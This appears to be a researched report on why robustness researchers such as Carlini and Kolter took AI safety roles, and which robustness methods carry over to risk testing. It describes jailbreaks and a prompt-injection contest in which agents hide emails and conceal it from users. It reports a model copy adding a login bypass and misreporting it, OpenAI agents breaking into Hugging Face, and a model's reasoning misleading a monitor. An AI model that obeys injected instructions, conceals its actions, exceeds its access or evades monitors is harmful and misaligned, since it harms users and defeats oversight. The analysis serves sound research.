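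Carlini remembers the dinner as the first time he heard someone seriously argue that advanced models might lead to bad outcomes. He had already written the bird-or-bicycle contest paper with Christiano, who worried about long-term risk, so if Carlini's memory is right, working together on that paper hadn't made him share the worry. He also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, but Hendrycks had deliberately kept extinction in the background of that paper, so Carlini's name on it doesn't show that he feared extinction by then.

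Carlini still thinks he was right about GPT-2, which he says hurt nobody, but he thinks his reasoning was wrong. The model was harmless only because it wasn't very capable, and the people he argued against were asking what better models might do.

He was recalling this six years later, so his account may be neater than what happened. But it doesn't flatter him, and it can be checked against the talks he gave at the time.

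### The lines that models crossed

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini wrote that he had reviewed his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found he had been "clearly and obviously wrong". He had considered language models "fun toys" with no practical use. He didn't change his mind after GPT-2, GPT-3 or even Google's PaLM, which could explain jokes.

Around 2021, Carlini thought that a language model trained to predict the next word or word fragment could never write more than a few coherent paragraphs. He was also fairly sure that such training wouldn't give a model any internal picture of the world, which would leave it a simple statistical predictor. Later models went past both of these limits.

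He had also begun to depend on the models himself. In August 2024, Willison quoted him as saying they made him at least 50% faster at writing code for his projects, an estimate based on a year of using them for a few hours every week.

After being wrong once, Carlini didn't become confident in the opposite view. He wouldn't have been surprised if models could do most economically useful mental work better than experts within three to five years, or if progress plateaued instead. He still suspected that some fundamental obstacle lay ahead, though he had no idea what it was. When he announced his move to Anthropic, he said he didn't expect full artificial general intelligence in the next two or three years, but with "large error bars". Eight days later he called it "possible" within three years. So his worry didn't depend on expecting such a system soon.

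### The argument from efficiency

*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* came out four days later, in the week between the two jobs. Carlini wrote it as a message to his earlier self. He argues that companies build AI because it does work cheaply and without complaint, and that the same qualities make harmful work cheap too.

Carlini's simplest case is spear phishing, in which a criminal researches a victim and then poses as someone the victim trusts. Suppose the research costs $300 of the criminal's time and one target in 100 hands over $5,000. The average return is $50, so each attempt loses $250, and the criminal will pursue only rich targets. If a model does the research for $3, each attempt on an ordinary person makes $47, even if the model is no better at lying than the criminal. Carlini noted that models had become 100 times cheaper over the previous three years.

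The word "ruthless" covers a different problem. A government that wants to watch everyone needs a great many people to do the watching, and some of them may refuse or talk to the press. A model won't do either, he argued. (Models do sometimes refuse, but he didn't expect a determined user to have much trouble with that.)

He arranged the dangers by how good the models would have to be:

| Models needed, in Carlini's view | Harm |
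|---|---|
| About as good as those of March 2025 | Phishing and other cyberattacks on a huge scale |
| A little better | Mass surveillance |
| Quite a bit better | Mass unemployment |
| Better than people at basically every task | One person makes a bioweapon; AI systems take the energy people need to live; AI systems eliminate humanity |

He calls the last row "Doom" and insists that it belongs on the same scale as the others. He wanted people who worry about biased software and people who worry about extinction to stop fighting each other, because they disagree mostly about how capable models will become.

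He also argued that extinction is less likely than the lesser harms and would come after them. This follows if every path to extinction passes through some lesser disaster first. But we can't infer from this how unlikely extinction is, and a less likely outcome can deserve more attention if it is far worse. Carlini used the point mainly as advice on persuasion, which he thought should start with the dangers people find plausible. He acknowledged that the argument fails if there is a "fast takeoff" from the first generally capable model to a superhuman one within days or weeks, but he thought this unlikely. He took more seriously the possibility that society gets used to the lesser harms.

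### Bioweapons and the limits of refusal

The essay treats bioweapons separately from extinction. Carlini cited a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that the models of the time gave would-be attackers no more help than the internet did. He worried that a later model with all the necessary knowledge would let one person work alone. A biological attack currently takes several kinds of expertise, and therefore accomplices, any of whom might go to the police.

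Carlini's background matters most to his argument that training models to refuse harmful requests will not reliably prevent misuse. He pointed out that jailbreaks can defeat refusals, and elsewhere in the essay he described attacks on models as his own area of research, in which a decade of work on defences had achieved far too little. He then argued that even if somebody solved jailbreaks, models would still be gullible. A person who asks for help finding a flaw in a program "so I can patch it" may intend to exploit it, and the model has little information to tell the difference.

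Carlini had made a related point in September 2024, while still at Google. In remarks quoted by Willison, he told people who worked on alignment that his own field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very little progress on one small problem. "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time," he said. So his doubts about making models safe were public before he joined a company known for warning about AI, although he wrote in March 2025 that he hadn't previously spoken publicly about the risks themselves.

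### Why he left Google DeepMind

Carlini's reasons for changing employers were mostly different from his reasons for worrying about AI risk. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers shouldn't read like press releases or legal briefs. He said DeepMind's leadership didn't share these beliefs. Getting approval to publish had become much harder, and he had managed it only by pushing hard for it.

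Carlini spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a university post and a new security nonprofit, for which he already had several potential funders. He said he chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought that he was better at technical work than at advising other people, and that he could leave a company after two months without wasting a donor's money.

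Concern about safety did affect where Carlini chose to work. He talked to Anthropic's staff for well over 20 hours and came away fairly confident that they cared about the same safety problems he did. They also gave him assurances about his freedom to work on these problems, though he admitted that other recruits might not get the same assurances.

Carlini might have stayed at DeepMind with the same fears if there had been no dispute over publication. He cited influence and the freedom to publish as reasons for moving, so recruitment explains much of the move, while progress in AI explains his change of mind. Someone who knew only that he had changed employers could easily confuse the two.

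### Cats, guacamole and models that work

Carlini gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Models in October 2025 and published it the next month as *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025). For years he had opened his talks with a picture of a cat that an attacker had altered so that a classifier called it guacamole. In the keynote, he asked whether anybody actually cared about turning cats into guacamole. He didn't regret spending eight years on the subject and thought researchers had learned a lot from it, but he no longer considered that particular attack a pressing danger.

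Carlini chose to talk about harm from models that work. He took the idea from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, which sorts uses of AI by whether they work and whether they do harm. Most of his examples, from tailored blackmail to mass surveillance, involve models that do what someone asks. Some don't fit that description, such as a coding assistant that deletes a company's database by mistake.

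Near the end, he returned to bioweapons. He said that almost everyone with the skill to make one today has also had the training to understand why nobody should. A model could give that skill to people who want to make a bioweapon but haven't had that training. He was uneasy about this argument because he generally thinks of software as a tool, and he wouldn't restrict hammers or debugging programs. But he does support restrictions on enriching uranium. Language models still felt like tools to him, but he thought it would be irresponsible to promise that they always would.

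He was more sceptical about misalignment, meaning a model that consistently acts to cause harm nobody asked for. He mostly disagreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and thought *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that ends in extinction, was quite unlikely. He objected just as much to people who dismiss such arguments as science fiction, because today's models would have sounded like science fiction ten years ago. He conceded that a machine better than people at everything probably could threaten humanity's existence, but said he didn't know how to do useful research on the problem.

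The essay helps clarify what Carlini does at Anthropic. He wrote that two or three years earlier he had spent almost all his time on adversarial examples and other attacks on models, but that he now spent about half of it on risks he would once have called science fiction. He was measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and looking for ways to stop jailbreaks that would let someone use a model to make a bioweapon. The first is a dangerous-capability evaluation and the second is work on safeguards, so he counts as having moved into frontier-risk research. His announcement had left that unclear, because he described the job only as adversarial machine learning and, more broadly, work on "safety and security".

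He reminded readers that he stood to gain financially if language models succeeded. He answered the question in his title with "I don't know".

### Finding real flaws

In the November essay, Carlini expected models to "soon" find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. He cited CyberGym, a benchmark of about a thousand programs with known flaws. The best model found about 13% of the flaws when the benchmark came out, and a newer one reached 66% with 30 attempts. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, which Carlini considered fair because an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked and ignore the rest.

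By February 2026 he and his colleagues at Anthropic had used a model to find 500 unknown flaws. He described the method to Security Cryptography Whatever:

1. They give the model a program fitted with a tool that detects memory errors.
2. They ask it to find an input that sets off the detector.
3. They run that input on a separate, clean copy of the program. If the detector goes off again, the flaw is real.

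They sent 122 such inputs to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He said Mozilla confirmed all of them as bugs and, as he remembered it, gave 22 of them official vulnerability numbers.

Website software has no such detector, so they had a second copy of the model check the first one's reports. This caught some odd mistakes, since the first copy sometimes added a way around the login page for convenience and later reported it as a discovery by mistake. Carlini still checked the serious findings by hand. One was the first flaw rated critical in Ghost, a publishing program, and it let a stranger take over a site.

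The model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could exploit remotely, including one that had been there for 23 years. "I have never found one of these in my life before," Carlini told [un]prompted, an AI security conference, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. A year earlier, in his essay on efficiency, he had given finding unknown Linux flaws as one of two examples of abilities so obviously dangerous that he didn't bother to argue the point.

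Carlini still didn't think the model was cleverer than he was. The blog post *fun toys* (2026) quotes him as saying he would win on 300 lines of self-contained code if he had as much time to reason as the model. But he couldn't read every file in the Linux kernel. As in his earlier efficiency argument, the model's advantage was that it was cheap and didn't get tired. He thought defenders would probably have the advantage eventually, but compared the transition to the Industrial Revolution.

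In April his employer, Anthropic, limited the release of its next model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners so that they could repair important systems first. Like Carlini, Anthropic expected defenders to win in the long run, but it warned that attackers might have the advantage in the short run. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) introduced Carlini that month by noting that the model was already identifying hundreds of bug fixes.

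In *Security expert*, Crilly (2026) reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own models were pure hype. A company does benefit when people believe its product is dangerously powerful, but the flaws are real whatever its motives, and Firefox's developers can judge bugs in their own code.

### Dealings with the US government

Robustness, Carlini's older specialty, became a political issue in June 2026. Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about concerns that people could jailbreak Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. The next day the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department would meet Carlini and two senior colleagues, Logan Graham and Dave Orr, on 15 June.

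Axios suggested that one way to satisfy the officials was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, which may not be achievable. Carlini had long doubted that it was. In a February 2025 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, his central prediction was that models would remain about as vulnerable as they were then. The government lifted the controls around the start of July, after Anthropic added safeguards. Axios reported the plan for the meeting but not what Carlini said there, so his part in the outcome is unknown. His selection suggests that the company valued his expertise in attacks, regardless of his views on extinction.

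### Progress or security experience?

Carlini fears misuse because he believes that models will be able to help people do great harm and that developers can't reliably prevent this. He had good grounds for the second belief by 2018, but a model that is easy to fool isn't much of a threat if it can't do anything. He accepted the first only after language models had passed the limits he had predicted. His estimate of what models could do changed between the dinner and the essay, as the progress explanation predicts.

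Progress in language models did more to change Carlini's mind than robustness research did. Without that progress, he would presumably still think of the models as toys. The robustness research gave him more reason to doubt that developers could make models refuse harmful requests, but he could have worried about unemployment and surveillance without it, since neither requires anyone to trick a model.

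His security experience also gave him some reason for calm. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he compared models to employees, who can make mistakes or act maliciously, so companies have someone else check their work. Developers could likewise limit an unreliable model with fixed rules, such as a program that never lets it type into a password box. Someone who thinks this way can watch defences fail for years and conclude only that nobody should give the model much power.

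It is harder to say exactly when he changed his mind. He gave dismissive talks until about 2021, and by 2023 he was using models every week. That year, he and others also published a method for automatically generating jailbreaks that look like nonsense to a person. Seeing old attacks work on much more capable models may also have influenced him, though he gives the models' capabilities, not that paper, as the reason he was wrong.

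Carlini's skill as an attacker probably made the later progress more vivid to him, since he could compare a model's work with his own. It has not clearly made him more afraid of extinction. He explained his doubts about that risk in November 2025, a few months before he presented the Linux flaws, and his later talks and interviews about bug-hunting were about a different danger.

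## Why were Zico Kolter, Yarin Gal and Nicolas Papernot chosen for safety posts?

Kolter, Gal and Papernot appear to have been chosen mostly for their technical knowledge and standing, judging by what their employers said. OpenAI wanted a director who understood robustness, the UK government needed senior researchers before an international summit, and CIFAR wanted scientific leaders for a new research programme. None of these jobs required a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. Kolter has since said that he takes loss of control over AI more seriously than he once did. Gal and Papernot have explained their posts by citing other aims, such as having an impact and making the technology beneficial.

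### Kolter's guarantees

Kolter is best known among robustness researchers for defences that come with a proof. In 2017 he and his student Eric Wong found a way to calculate an upper limit on how much any permitted change to the input could worsen a deep network's answer, and to train the network to lower that limit.

Deep networks are hard to check because they contain many bends. A common kind of unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so its output bends at zero. If the permitted alterations to a picture can push one unit's input anywhere from −1 to 3, the output stays at 0 until the input reaches 0, then rises to 3. With thousands of such units, checking every combination of bends would take far too long.

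Wong and Kolter replaced each bent line with the triangle that encloses it. The triangle's top edge runs straight from an output of 0 (at an input of −1) to an output of 3 (at an input of 3). At an input of 0, the real unit can only output 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. The triangles make the calculation manageable but include outputs that the real network could never produce. If the network still gives the right label in this exaggerated worst case, no permitted alteration can change that label. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the picture might still be safe.

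Kolter returned to adversarial attacks because of language models. His team worked with Carlini on the 2023 method for generating jailbreaks automatically. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that December, Kolter (2023) joked that after years of working on such attacks he thought he "was finally out".

### The seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment to its board on 8 August, saying he added "expertise in AI safety and alignment". It cited his work on guaranteed robustness and automated jailbreaks. Board chair Bret Taylor praised his technical understanding and said it would help OpenAI make general AI benefit all of humanity. Kolter said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* that he looked forward to sharing his expertise on "AI safety and robustness", and neither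 he nor OpenAI mentioned catastrophe.

This is close to what the recruitment explanation predicts. OpenAI also needed someone with standing. It had moved Mądry out of Preparedness the month before, and senators had just written to Altman about safety. Kolter was a department head, and the company already knew him. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that he attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015.

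Kolter joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose job at the time was to make recommendations. Altman was also a member but left later in 2024, and Kolter became chair.

### What the committee can do

The committee became much more prominent in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. Its nonprofit kept control of a new for-profit company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) names Kolter as the committee's chair and names no other director.

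The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit's board, but he can attend that board's meetings and see the information its members receive. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The agreement also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.

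The committee's strongest power is to require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. For example, if testers found that a new model fell short of "High" in biology, the Preparedness Framework might let the company release it, but the committee could still refuse. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among its conditions. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

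When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever used that authority, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who opposed the reorganisation, quotes him as saying that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

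So the committee has done more than approve whatever was put before it. But according to the report, it is still unknown when and why the committee used its powers, so it's hard to tell why OpenAI didn't resist. OpenAI may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

The campaigners also found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own, and all its members were part-time. They could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents before those agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

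### What Kolter has said about catastrophe

Kolter describes the committee's work broadly. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told O'Brien, and he mentioned leaked data, stolen models, bioweapons, cyberattacks and the effects of chatbots on mental health. Existential risk is still within the committee's remit, but someone who cared mainly about the other risks could find plenty to do there.

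An undated podcast summary from Carnegie Mellon University sorts Kolter's concerns into four kinds. He discussed three of them at greater length in a February 2025 interview with Buck Shlegeris, published as *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*.

| Kind of risk | Example | Kolter's view in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | An email tricks an AI assistant into leaking its user's files | Already a problem, but companies have a business reason to fix it |
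| Effects on society | Lost jobs, harm to mental health | Not one of the three kinds he discussed |
| Malicious use | Someone uses a model to make a bioweapon | Companies are getting better at assessing it, but the right safeguards are unclear |
| Loss of control | A superintelligent system that nobody can restrain | Needs more research, and the one he was least certain about |

He expected security flaws to become serious first, then malicious use, then loss of control. But he didn't want researchers to put off work on the later dangers, because those are much bigger.

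He said that loss of control had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him but was becoming much more tangible, and added, "maybe I'm late to the game". He had considered the research of a few years earlier speculative at the time, but no longer did. He also said that he did little academic work on the subject himself.

Kolter had spent years on provable defences and had taken money for robustness research from a funder worried about catastrophe, yet by his own account he long found the idea of losing control of AI hypothetical. This counts against both the robustness-first and the concern-first explanations, at least for that fear. Progress in AI more likely changed his mind. He told O'Brien that very few people, even in machine learning, had anticipated "the explosion of capabilities, the explosion of risks".

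But he didn't say when his view had changed. If it changed before August 2024, that may have been one reason he accepted the seat. It could also have changed afterwards, perhaps because of what he saw at OpenAI. The month after Kolter joined, *Zico Kolter* (Stebbings, 2024) listed the topics of a podcast interview, including why he thought it wrong to compare AI to nuclear weapons. That doesn't show whether his view had already changed, since someone can reject the comparison because the two technologies work or spread differently, and still think AI could be catastrophic.

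Kolter sees a connection between his research and loss of control. He told Shlegeris that models which follow directions better would be easier to control, so progress on nearer problems would help with loss of control but wouldn't solve it. Although he made his name by calculating guarantees, he thought nobody could yet say how much any piece of research lowered the chance of catastrophe. "This is all just vibes, right now," he said, so he wasn't claiming that his robustness work had made extinction measurably less likely.

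Kolter thought AI systems that companies used only internally would not become the main concern in the near future, because widely available models offered more opportunity for misuse. That expectation looks worse in hindsight, since about seventeen months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. He had said that internal systems might eventually become the main concern, and that he wanted to keep his views flexible because things could change quickly.

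### Gray Swan

Kolter also has a commercial interest in robustness. He is the co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks. In its announcement, OpenAI disclosed the advisory role but not whether he owned shares.

Kolter told Shlegeris that the company has two kinds of customer. AI developers use its testing tools, including an "arena" where members of the public try to break their models. Other businesses buy the protection, often for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. A shop, for example, may not want its customer-service chatbot to write code for anyone who asks. Kolter expected the big developers to build their own protection, because reliability is central to their products.

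Someone with his skills can therefore build a business on robustness without any view about extinction. Demand grew in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's strongest models over fears of jailbreaks. Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, an interview with Kolter and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that people were suddenly talking about the subject everywhere.

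Kolter's two roles could conflict. He chairs a committee that reviews whether OpenAI's models are safe enough, while a company he partly owns sells testing to leading AI developers. He might be too lenient because he is reluctant to offend a customer, or too strict because he might gain if developers decided they needed more outside testing. OpenAI promised California that it would have conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain says the company hasn't disclosed the details.

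### Gal and networks that know when they are guessing

Gal's best-known research addresses a weakness in the simple detector from the first section, which treats a network's prediction as reliable whenever its highest probability is high. Many different settings of a network's parameters may fit the training data about equally well. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar inputs and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so large differences are a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

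Training many networks to see whether their answers differ would take a lot of computation. In 2016 Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed a substitute that needs much less. It uses dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Developers normally stop using dropout once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network several times, and compared the answers. They showed that this approximates a Bayesian calculation, which weights many possible parameter settings by how well each explains the data.

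Suppose a classifier must choose between cat and dog, and its operator runs two pictures through it four times each.

| Picture | Probability of "cat" in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Animal too blurred to identify | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Object unlike anything in the training data | 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50 |

The averages are identical, but every run gives an ambiguous result for the first picture, while the results for the second conflict. A single run on the second picture would have looked nearly certain, and the simple detector would have missed it. The method can still fail because the runs share most of their parameters and may all be wrong in the same way.

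Before he entered government, Gal presented this kind of safety as a practical problem. According to Oxford's Department of Computer Science, companies couldn't yet use deep learning safely and responsibly, so his fellowship on safe and robust AI planned to set public challenges based on real industry problems and have researchers compete to build tools for them.

### Gal at the UK Taskforce

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced Gal as its research director on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. He was the first person to hold the title, according to Christ Church, Oxford's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. He kept his post as an associate professor.

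The UK government wanted a team that could evaluate the most capable models, because more capable models might make cyberattacks and biological threats worse, and it didn't want AI companies "marking their own homework". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding document for the team's successor, said that people's ability to develop powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them safe".

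The Taskforce gave a much less specific reason for choosing Gal. The announcement called him "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning" and listed his position at Oxford. It didn't mention his work on uncertainty or any fear of catastrophe. The Taskforce was trying to build up experience as fast as it could, and a well-known professor would also help it recruit others.

Gal later said in a recruitment quotation for the AI Security Institute, as the body is now called, that it was "at the centre of the action where true impact can be made" and that he was excited about how quickly opportunities were appearing. On the same page, his colleague Geoffrey Irving praised the institute's focus on "making AI and AGI go well". Both remarks are vague, and Gal's could describe almost any influential job, though Irving's at least refers to how advanced AI turns out. The institute chose both quotations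 to attract applicants, so they aren't much evidence of what either man fears.

### Papernot's attacks and private data

Papernot helped to show that attackers can fool a network without seeing inside it. Many companies let customers send inputs to a model and receive only its answers. Papernot and his colleagues sent inputs to such a model and used its answers to train a substitute that imitated it. They added new inputs to help the substitute learn where the original switched from one answer to another. Then they made adversarial examples for the substitute, whose parameters they knew, and many of these also fooled the original.

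Papernot has also worked on privacy, which his CIFAR profile lists alongside these attacks. A model trained on medical records may reveal something about the patients in them. Papernot and his collaborators developed Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, which divides the records among many "teacher" models so that each patient's data goes to only one. The teachers then vote on unlabelled examples, and a "student" model learns from the results.

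Suppose 100 teacher models vote on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and 80 say yes and 20 say no. Removing one patient from the data can change at most one teacher's vote. If the developers add random noise of a few votes to each total, an outsider can't tell whether that patient was included, but the noise is very unlikely to overturn a lead of 60. The developers release only the student model, which never saw the patient records.

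In an interview with Brooks about his Canadian appointment, Papernot said that studying malicious behaviour gave his group "a worst-case perspective on AI performance". In robustness research, the worst case is the most damaging thing an attacker can do within the threat model, such as making a classifier misread a road sign or extracting one patient's diagnosis, and not necessarily a disaster for society. Papernot's own example was machine unlearning (removing data from a model after training), which grew out of the group's privacy research.

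### The Canadian programme

Canada's government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and the following month CIFAR named Papernot and Catherine Régis, a law professor, as co-directors of the associated research programme. They chair the council that sets the programme's priorities and decides what to fund. Schmidt Sciences' page *Nicolas Papernot* still lists him as a co-director.

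In the Research Money article *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, Lowey (2025) put the programme's budget at $27 million and reported that the co-directors wanted AI safety and adoption to go together. Lowey also reported that the institute has no regulatory powers. Papernot therefore can't stop a release, unlike Kolter.

Its first call was to fund up to six projects with as much as $100,000 each, according to The Logic, on topics including identifying AI-generated content and training language models on machine-made data. When CIFAR announced its Catalyst Grants, Papernot and Régis said they were excited by the breadth of the projects, which ranged from misinformation to the safe use of AI in scientific discovery. Later work has covered fake evidence in court and unequal treatment of languages.

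The remit leaves room for work on catastrophic risk. The council took guidance from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that reasoning models and agents were adding to the risks of AI. In August 2025 CIFAR also publicised a call for alignment research. But a director could spend the whole budget on worthwhile projects without funding any work on extinction risk.

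Papernot and Régis told Brooks that unsafe AI would be "unsustainable", and that safety was essential for AI to remain a meaningful technology. Papernot told The Logic that better public education could make people "more comfortable" using AI. He doesn't sound in either remark as if he is trying to prevent a disaster. He had co-written OpenAI's 2017 post connecting adversarial examples with the control of superhuman agents, so he had known of that concern for years, but it is unclear whether he shares it.

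### Does taking the job show concern about catastrophe?

Accepting a safety post is reasonable evidence that a researcher thinks catastrophic AI risk deserves attention. Busy professors turn down many invitations, and they are more likely to accept one if they think the work matters. A researcher who considered the risk absurd would probably not want to spend meetings discussing it, or lend their name to an organisation that took it seriously.

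When Christiano explained why he joined Kolter's committee in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these numbers were his own beliefs, not the output of a model. He also wrote that the other committee members took the issues seriously. That is some evidence about Kolter, but it doesn't show what probability Kolter would give, and a new member has reason to be polite about his colleagues.

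But we know Christiano's view from his statement, and we could have inferred much less from his seat alone. In 2024 the same committee included Altman, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. The membership list alone doesn't show that they all shared one opinion about extinction. Krueger, who feared extinction, worked with the same Taskforce as Gal, so the UK post doesn't show what Gal believed either.

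Accepting a safety post is weaker evidence that a researcher fears catastrophe if the post also attracts people who don't. In an invented example, half of all suitable researchers fear catastrophe, and 80% of those would accept a given post. If 60% of the others would accept it too, perhaps because it brings influence or interesting problems, then about 57% of those who accept are worried, barely more than the original half. If the post were at a campaign against extinction and only 5% of the others would take it, the figure would be about 94%. The posts that Kolter, Gal and Papernot took are much more like the first post.

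All three kept their university jobs, so they could accept the posts without their careers depending on the importance of catastrophic risk. Even a sceptic might accept such a post to steer money or attention towards more ordinary problems.

The appointment dates do little to explain why the three were chosen, since each man took his post within months of an institution creating the body he joined. Kolter could have accepted a seat on OpenAI's safety committee because of the other risks on his list, even if he still found loss of control hypothetical when OpenAI asked him.

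## Which robustness methods carry over to testing for catastrophic risk?

Three methods from robustness research carry over to testing for catastrophic risk: stating a threat model, judging a system by its worst case, and adaptive evaluation. They are more useful for testing safeguards than for finding out what a model can do. A researcher can use all three without fearing catastrophe, so employers had reason to want robustness researchers whatever their views on catastrophic risk.

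### Saying what the attacker can do

Mądry and colleagues used a threat model that set an exact limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes its threat models in words. A pixel limit is no use when the attacker writes in English, so people who test language models have to define the permitted attacks some other way.

A test can limit where the attacker can write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by Gray Swan, Kolter's security company. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. Each contestant controlled a fixed part of one such source. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause, but the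 agent took only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant writes part of a fake marketing email, and wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened, so that a user who saw only that reply would have no reason to suspect anything.

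Real attackers rarely know this much about an agent's conversation, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is fair with regard to information, but a more skilful attacker who knew as much could still do better.

Governments use this kind of testing too. The UK's AI Security Institute sponsored the contest and helped design its scenarios. Staff from the institute and a US government counterpart are among the paper's authors, and both bodies received the full data.

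### One failure in 10,000

Robustness researchers usually want to know whether any permitted attack succeeds, which can happen even when most attacks fail. In the contest, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate among 13 models, but contestants still found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5%, and contestants found at least one in all 37.

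A low failure rate can still give a persistent attacker good odds. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. It holds in any one attempt with probability 0.9999, so it holds in all of 10,000 attempts with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

If a safeguard fails about once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 1,000 attempts and about 95% over 30,000. To keep that chance to 1% over 10,000 attempts, the developer would need a safeguard that fails only about once in a million. That means going from four to six "nines", the measure of reliability that Hendrycks and Mazeika used.

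Real attempts are not independent, which can make the true figure much lower or higher. Suppose that the safeguard responds to a given prompt in the same way every time, and that exactly one of 10,000 possible prompts gets past it. A prompt picked at random still succeeds once in 10,000 times, but the result of 10,000 attempts depends on how the attacker uses them:

| What the attacker does | Chance of at least one success |
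|---|---|
| Picks one prompt at random and repeats it | 0.01% |
| Picks a new prompt at random each time, sometimes repeating one | 63% |
| Works through the list, trying each prompt once | 100% |

An attacker who finds a prompt that works can also keep using it or give it to other people. In the contest, one contestant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, even the Claude and GPT models, which were among the most robust, failed again at least half the time. The average success rate over everyone's attempts is almost irrelevant for someone who already has a working attack.

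Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. A company that notices an attack can block it or close the attacker's account, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

The same problem affects safeguards used together. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 would jointly miss only one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but they may not be. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of an attack that a Claude model had carried out on real systems. The model's written reasoning called the surroundings a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, compared with about 50% when it could not. The model's mistake had also misled the monitor, making it a much weaker second safeguard than it appeared.

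### Attackers who adapt

Carlini and his co-authors broke published defences in 2018 by designing an attack for each one. Gray Swan gets a similar result by letting contestants see how an agent responds and revise their attacks.

An earlier and larger Gray Swan contest tested 22 agents in 44 scenarios. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), contestants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 (about one in 30) made an agent break its rules, for example by opening data it wasn't authorised to see or making an illicit payment. The organisers then built a benchmark from high-impact attacks and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. It took so few tries partly because the organisers had chosen the attacks for their impact.

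A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date, however. In the later contest, none of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. A developer who tested a strong new model only with attacks collected from weak ones would therefore overestimate its robustness. Dziemian and colleagues plan to write new scenarios for every round, and note that adaptive attacks have easily broken through defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

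Some developers now discuss these contests in the documents they publish with a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes the recurring contest, which Gray Swan had held six times by August 2026. Reflection had also entered the model in a three-week public competition that offered prizes for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them.

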